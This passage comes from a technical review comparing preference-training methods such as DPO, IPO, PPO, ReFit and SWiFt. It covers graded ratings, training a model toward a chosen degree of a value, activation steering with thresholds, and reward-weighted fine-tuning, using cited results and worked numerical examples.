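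In two tests, Amini and colleagues scored answers with a classifier and varied $\beta$ to find the best combinations of high reward and low KL divergence. When they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, the offset version of DPO produced 66% to 100% of the best combinations, depending on the number of pairs. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to avoid toxic text, the offset version produced all of the best combinations with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs and 57% with 10,000. With the two smaller datasets, it cut toxicity almost in half, while standard DPO barely reduced it.

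Some of the gain on film reviews may come from giving less weight to pairs with similar scores. Scores ran from 0 to 2, and two reviews with the same sentiment could differ by at most 0.5, so the initial weight of such a pair was at most a third.

A third test used human ratings of Reddit summaries on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 compared the two methods on 100 posts at each of five sampling temperatures, which control how random the text is. The offset version won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons, a much weaker result than in the tests that used a classifier.

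Wang and colleagues compared standard, margin and scaled DPO on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using human grades. Their length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates were 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0%, respectively, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, all three scored between 52.6% and 52.9%, below the starting model's 55.7%.

How raters expressed the strength of their preferences made more difference. When Wang and colleagues built the pairs from separate ratings of each answer instead of direct comparisons, standard DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate was only 32.6%. Separate ratings miss small differences. Raters who compared the answers directly consistently preferred one in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

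Afsharrad and colleagues also derive a version of DPO with learned thresholds, but they haven't tested it.

### What grades leave out

Learned thresholds turn grades into numbers, but the spacing between those numbers depends on how consistently raters use the grades rather than on what the answers are worth. Grades therefore still can't determine every trade-off between prompts. The top grade also covers any difference above its threshold, however large. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, raters choose "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't, but also when the answers differ greatly in readability and formatting. A dangerous medical error and a badly formatted list could therefore get the same grade.

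A single grade can also hide that one response is better on some aspects of quality and worse on others. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found explicit conflicts of this kind in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples.

Raters often disagree about the grade. Three to five people graded most pairs in HelpSteer2, and their agreement was 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.878 by using only the three most similar grades for each pair and dropping pairs with wide disagreement or an average near zero. This cleaning mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. In their best setup, training with the scaled loss scored 1.0 point higher on RewardBench than training with the standard loss, while keeping the widely disputed pairs and using every grade lowered the score by 1.4 points.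 Afsharrad and colleagues learn one set of thresholds for all raters, so their method can't correct for a rater who calls every small improvement significant.

Grades may also become less informative as models improve. As Llama 2's answers got better during development, annotators marked a larger share of pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure".

A reward model that predicts grades well may still not produce a better policy, though there is some evidence that a better reward model helps. Wang and colleagues' best reward model scored 94.1% on RewardBench, and PPO with it reached a 43.8% win rate on AlpacaEval 2. PPO with an older reward model, which scored 88.8% on RewardBench, reached 38.2%. But the two reward models differed in their training data and starting model as well as their loss. The training method made a larger difference. REINFORCE, an older online method that uses no critic, reached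 57.6% with the same new reward model.

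## Training a model towards a chosen degree of a value or outcome

Some tasks need a specific degree of a value or outcome, such as mild support for tradition. If preference pairs record only which answer shows more of it, DPO keeps training the model to show more, even past the target. Labelling answers by their distance from the target solves this in principle, but there is little evidence from real models. In one study, SFT on numerical ratings shifted models' moral judgements in the intended direction, while DPO mostly didn't. In another, two methods that used numerical rewards beat DPO on most tests, but a method that only imitated the best-scoring attempts sometimes did about as well.

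### A direction without a stopping point

Suppose a developer scores answers from −2 (strongly rejects tradition) to +2 (strongly supports it) and wants answers at +1. A user asks whether to skip a family holiday to travel with friends. An answer at +1 gives some weight to the family custom, and one at +2 insists on keeping it. If labellers always prefer the answer that supports tradition more, they choose +1 over 0 and +2 over +1. These labels don't mark +1 as the target, and DPO's optimal policy gives only answers at +2.

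Less consistent labels hardly change this. If labellers choose the higher of two neighbouring degrees only 73% of the time, their scores differ by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's best policy then multiplies the ratio of the higher degree's probability to the lower's by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

IPO has a finite target for each margin, so a developer could adjust $\tau$ until the average answer is at +1. Suppose the reference model gives each of the five degrees a probability of 20%, and the comparisons sample them equally. IPO's formula then gives an average of +1 when $\tau$ is about 0.35, but only 26% of the answers are at +1, while 46% are at +2. The average is right because answers that are too strong balance answers that are too weak. Stopping DPO early can also produce the right average without making +1 the most common degree.

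### Labelling by closeness to the target

The developer can instead ask which answer is closer to +1. An answer at +1 then beats one at +2, and answers at 0 and +2 tie. The table shows the best policies for IPO with both kinds of label (ties are decided at random) and for PPO with a numerical reward.

| Training | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
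| IPO, stronger answer preferred | 4.8% | 8.4% | 14.8% | 26.1% | 45.9% |
| IPO, closer answer preferred | 4.8% | 8.5% | 20.0% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| PPO, squared-distance reward | 0.0% | 1.0% | 21.0% | 57.0% | 21.0% |

The PPO reward for an answer of degree $d$ is

$$r(d) = -(d-1)^2$$

This gives 0 at the target, −1 at 0 or +2, −4 at −1 and −9 at −2. The table uses $\beta = 1$, and a smaller $\beta$ would concentrate more answers at +1. Squaring the distance is a choice to penalize a miss of three degrees nine times as much as a miss of one, whereas a closeness label records only which miss is smaller. Offline training can use the same numbers if the developer replaces the prices in Whitfill and Slocum's loss with reward differences.

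Closeness labels also suit DPO, because an infinite margin in favour of +1 is no longer a problem. They suit ORPO less well, because if a pair contains answers at −2 and −1, ORPO's SFT term trains the policy to copy the one at −1, which is two degrees from the target. KTO needs a cut-off for which answers count as good. If only +1 does, answers at +2 and −2 get the same label.

Teaching a model a chosen degree of a value also requires pairs of answers that are close in degree, such as +1 against +2. These answers may be very similar, and Razin and colleagues found that pairs with similar hidden embeddings cause the most likelihood displacement. Removing such pairs to avoid this would also remove the information the model needs to stop at the chosen degree.

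Datasets for training on values often leave out pairs whose answers are about equally aligned with the value. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) uses DPO to train models on 49 values separately, with 4,000 pairs for each. It keeps only pairs in which one answer is clearly more aligned with the value. This should make the labels more reliable, but they still record only which answer is more aligned, not by how much.

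### Measuring the degree of a value

Closeness labels and numerical rewards both depend on measuring the degree, which is difficult. In *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), several language models rated texts from −10 to +10 on how strongly they opposed or supported a value. The highest and lowest ratings of the same text differed by 7.1 points on average. In 48% of cases, the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value.

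Ranking texts against each other worked better than rating them directly. To score an answer, Kim and colleagues have a model rank it among texts with known scores, repeat this with other texts, and find the score that best fits the rankings. In their tests, this reduced the average range to 2.8 points and disagreement about direction to 29%. The order of the scores matched human labels for 84.2% of pairs, compared with 77.4% for direct ratings.

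The resulting scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, which is enough to reverse some labels of which answer is closer to the target. If the target is 5 and two answers have true scores of 4 and 7, the first is closer. But if the scoring model puts each answer 1.4 points too low, at 2.6 and 5.6, the second looks closer.

The scores also aren't comparable between values. Kim and colleagues fit them separately for each value, so +5 for tradition and +5 for achievement don't represent the same amount of support.

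### Uneven responses to the same request

Kim and colleagues used this scoring method to test whether models can express a value to a requested degree. They asked ten models, mostly from 2025, to answer 500 prompts as someone who strongly rejects, slightly rejects, slightly values or strongly values something. They did this for 32 values, duties and rights, and compared each answer's score with the score of the model's ordinary answer.

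The effect varied by value. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism could be raised but was hard to lower. Many other values moved both ways, though by different amounts. Security moved mostly downwards, probably because the models already supported it strongly, which left little room to raise it.

The size of the shift also varied by model. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted least, especially when asked to reject a value such as benevolence. Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted most.

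Targets for several values interfered with each other when requested together. When one value had a target of +2, two had +1, and the others had −1 and −2, the value at +2 dominated the answer. Negative targets mostly weakened the answer's support for a value without making the answer oppose it. When universalism, which includes concern for all people, had a target of +2, the models could express less conformity even if conformity had a target of +1.

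These experiments changed prompts and, in some cases, the model's internal activations. They did not train models with DPO, so they don't show how DPO would respond to closeness labels. But they suggest that developers should measure the result for each value separately, because a setting of $\beta$ that produces mild support for one value may have almost no effect on another.

### Survey ratings as training data

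*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai et al., 2025) compares DPO with training on numerical ratings. The researchers wrote 594 statements expressing ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including tradition, achievement, security and benevolence. They combined the statements with differently worded survey questions to make 16,000 examples in which the model had to rate a statement from 1 to 6.

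For each value, Nie and colleagues used SFT to train a separate LoRA adapter to rate that value's statements at 1 and keep its original ratings for statements about the other values. Because DPO had no ratings to learn from, they paired each statement with a generated one that expressed an opposing view. The chosen answer was the opposing statement for the target value and the original statement for the other nine.

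On unseen statements, SFT lowered the target value's rating by an average of 2.3 points for Falcon3 7B, 2.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.6 for Qwen3 8B. Ratings of the other values changed by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points, respectively. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 1.3 to 2.3 points, and scores on GSM8K fell by 0.2 to 2.0. Nie and colleagues report these results for SFT but not for DPO.

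They compared the methods on about 2,800 Reddit posts asking whether the poster behaved badly in a personal conflict. GPT-4o had labelled each post with the main value at stake and the verdict that someone less committed to that value would probably give. The models chose between three verdicts, and the table shows how far training moved their probabilities in the expected direction. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from one verdict to its opposite counts as 20, and moving them to the neutral verdict counts as 15.

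| Model | SFT on ratings | DPO | Steering attention outputs | Steering block outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | −3.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

The two steering methods add a fixed vector to the model's activations without training the model. DPO's average movements are small, but individual values moved further, in both directions. With Qwen, DPO moved judgements about universalism by 8.3 in the intended direction and judgements about achievement by 8.3 in the wrong one.

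This is evidence against this DPO setup, but it doesn't show that the missing numbers caused the poor results. The SFT examples required a single number and the Reddit test required a single verdict, whereas DPO trained on whole sentences. Nie and colleagues also chose the DPO checkpoint by its margin on held-out pairs, and a wider margin doesn't necessarily mean better behaviour on another task.

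The SFT target was also at the bottom of the scale, so the experiment didn't test whether training can lower a value to an intermediate rating. SFT kept the nontarget values close to their original levels, which is indirect evidence that it can hold a rating in place.

Even when SFT changed the survey ratings, behaviour didn't always change to match. Lowering conformity moved the Reddit verdicts slightly the wrong way in all three models. Most conformity statements were about following rules or showing restraint. When Nie and colleagues rewrote them to describe actions, the results rose from −3.6 to 3.6 for Falcon, from −2.4 to 2.8 for Llama and from −3.0 to 2.0 for Qwen. Rewriting universalism statements in the opposite way reduced Qwen's result from 14.6 to −11.8. A survey rating therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed degree of behaviour.

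Raising a value had less effect than lowering it. Training the models to rate a value at 6 moved the verdicts by averages of 0.6, 3.6 and 2.1 in the intended direction. The models' ratings were already high, as they were for security in the prompting experiments.

### Steering up to a threshold

Activation steering can include a stopping point. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, train a simple classifier to detect a value from the model's hidden embedding $e$. The classifier outputs the probability $\sigma(w \cdot e + b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned. If it is below a threshold $P_0$, they move the embedding in the direction of $w$ by

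$$\epsilon = \frac{\log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - w \cdot e - b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

This is the smallest move that reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, the classifier currently gives 62%, and $w$ has length 2, the move is 0.85. If the classifier already gives 90% or more, the embedding does not change.

Three people judged answers from Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model, and found that Jin and colleagues' method made the answer prioritise the requested value in 79% to 87% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% for prompting. But the method's threshold measures how confidently a classifier detects the value, which may not match how strongly the answer supports it. The method was less successful with the value of power than with other values. Jin and colleagues leave assigning specific weights to several values for future work.

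Steering can also reduce a model's general ability. On four MMLU subjects unrelated to the values, the average score fell from 47.6% to 27.2% when steering applied to every prompt, but only to 45.5% when a separate detector limited steering to prompts related to a value. The experiments included an SFT baseline but not DPO.

### Broader claims about preference methods

Some papers make stronger claims about preference training than their experiments support. Kim and colleagues argue that preference methods tend to capture surface-level choices and miss the motives behind them. They cite earlier work for this and don't measure it themselves. Jin and colleagues argue that SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback can't guarantee that a model will follow its intended values consistently, but no method in their experiments guarantees this either.

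Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) write in *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* that DPO and IPO don't fully account for "more fine-grained preferences". They train models to cite sources, and "fine-grained" here means judging each statement in an answer separately. They built 95,263 preference pairs and report better citations than the methods they compared against. Separate judgements can show which statement has a bad citation, but a preference between two versions of a statement doesn't record how much better one is.

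### Replies that raise $0, $60 and $65

Developers can count the results of many narrow tasks. Suppose a charity tests three replies to a potential donor, and they raise \$0, \$60 and \$65. Preference pairs record only which reply is better, so the \$5 gain from \$60 to \$65 is recorded the same way as the \$60 gain from \$0 to \$60.

The difference matters when a model can't get every pair right. Suppose the two possible replies to one donor would raise \$60 and \$0, and the two to another would raise \$65 and \$60. A model that chooses correctly only for the first donor raises \$120, while one that chooses correctly only for the second raises \$65, even though both get half the pairs right.

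With good-or-bad labels, the result depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off is \$50, the \$60 and \$65 replies are both labelled good, so the labels favour the model that raises \$120. If the cut-off is \$62, the \$60 and \$0 replies are both labelled bad. The first donor's replies then have the same label, and the labels favour the model that raises only \$65.

Pair labels can also be misleading when results vary. Suppose reply A always raises \$60, while reply B raises \$65 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. Reply B averages \$58.50, so A is better. But if each label compares one result from each reply, B wins 90% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of B over A by about 3.5 billion. More labels don't help, because B would still win about 90% of the comparisons.

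### Fine-tuning weighted by the reward

Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, keep the numerical reward but avoid online training. They want to maximise the average reward of the policy's own answers, using answers from an earlier policy $\pi_0$. The average can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

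Any positive number $u$ is at least $1 + \log u$. If no reward is negative, replacing the ratio with 1 plus its logarithm therefore gives a lower bound. Only one part of that bound depends on the new policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[r(x,y)\, \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Maximising this objective is SFT with each answer weighted by its reward, a method called ReFit. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. If the three charity replies start out equally likely, their probabilities become 0%, 48% and 52%, so ReFit eliminates the reply that raises nothing but barely distinguishes the other two. The average donation rises from \$41.67 to \$62.60.

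ReFit is less effective when the rewards are close together. In the tradition example, the reward $9 - (d-1)^2$ ranges from 0 to 9. Starting from equal probabilities, ReFit's best policy assigns only 30% probability to the target of +1 and 27% to each of its neighbours. Adding a positive constant to every reward would bring the probabilities closer together.

A second version, SWiFt, standardises the rewards for each prompt by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. The charity replies then have weights of −1.15, 0.51 and 0.65, so training lowers the probability of the reply that raises nothing. Because that weight is negative, the objective can keep rising as the reply's probability approaches zero, so SWiFt, like DPO, may have no finite best policy. Mukherjee and colleagues' algorithm stops training after one pass through the data.

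Standardising also removes differences in importance between prompts. Replies that raise \$0, \$0.60 and \$0.65 get exactly the same weights as replies that raise 100 times as much. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that standardising does no harm if one policy is best for every prompt. But if a model has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others, SWiFt has discarded the information about how much each prompt matters, which Whitfill and Slocum's prices provide.

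### Results against DPO

Mukherjee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six sets of questions about science, general knowledge, databases and maths. In each conversation, a simulated user asked for a solution, encouraged the model to think further and then asked for a final answer. The model attempted each task three times, and GPT-4o scored the conversations from 0 to 10.

They compared ReFit and SWiFt with the untrained model and four other training methods. STaR-GATE uses SFT on the highest-scoring attempts, and STaR-GATE-D adds distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. StepDPO trains on preferences between replies at each step of the conversation, and ordinary DPO compares final answers without the conversation. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six datasets. In the thinking mode, they prompted the model to put its reasoning between tags.

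| Method | How it uses the score | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWiFt | Standardised weight | 66.2% | 65.9% |
| ReFit | Weight | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| STaR-GATE | Selects the best attempts | 64.1% | 57.3% |
| STaR-GATE-D | Selects the best attempts | 55.4% | 58.6% |
| StepDPO | Order only | 48.6% | 56.3% |
| DPO | Order only | 49.1% | 56.0% |

SWiFt was more accurate than both DPO methods in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the gains to using the full reward. The standard-mode results are weak evidence for this, because STaR-GATE matched ReFit while using the reward only to select attempts, so most of DPO's shortfall in that mode must come from something else. The thinking-mode results are better evidence, because ReFit beat both versions of STaR-GATE by about five to six points.

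Some of DPO's shortfall may be due to formatting. In the thinking mode, the DPO model used the requested tags less often than the untrained model on all six datasets. On one set of science questions, it used them in 9% of answers, compared with 75% for the untrained model and 98% for SWiFt. Similarly, in Li's comparison on school maths problems, the choice of method mattered most when the score depended on the answer's format.

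DPO beat SWiFt only on maths tutoring problems in the standard mode, where it answered 21.0% correctly and SWiFt answered 9.7%. But SWiFt's conversations had a higher average score from GPT-4o, which is the score SWiFt was trained to raise (2.43 compared with 1.85). In 3 of the 12 tests, SWiFt's average score was still lower than the untrained model's.

Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test PPO or GRPO, partly because, they say, these methods need a reward model that scores individual tokens. But GRPO can use a single score for a whole answer, as it did in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, so it could have used GPT-4o's scores too.
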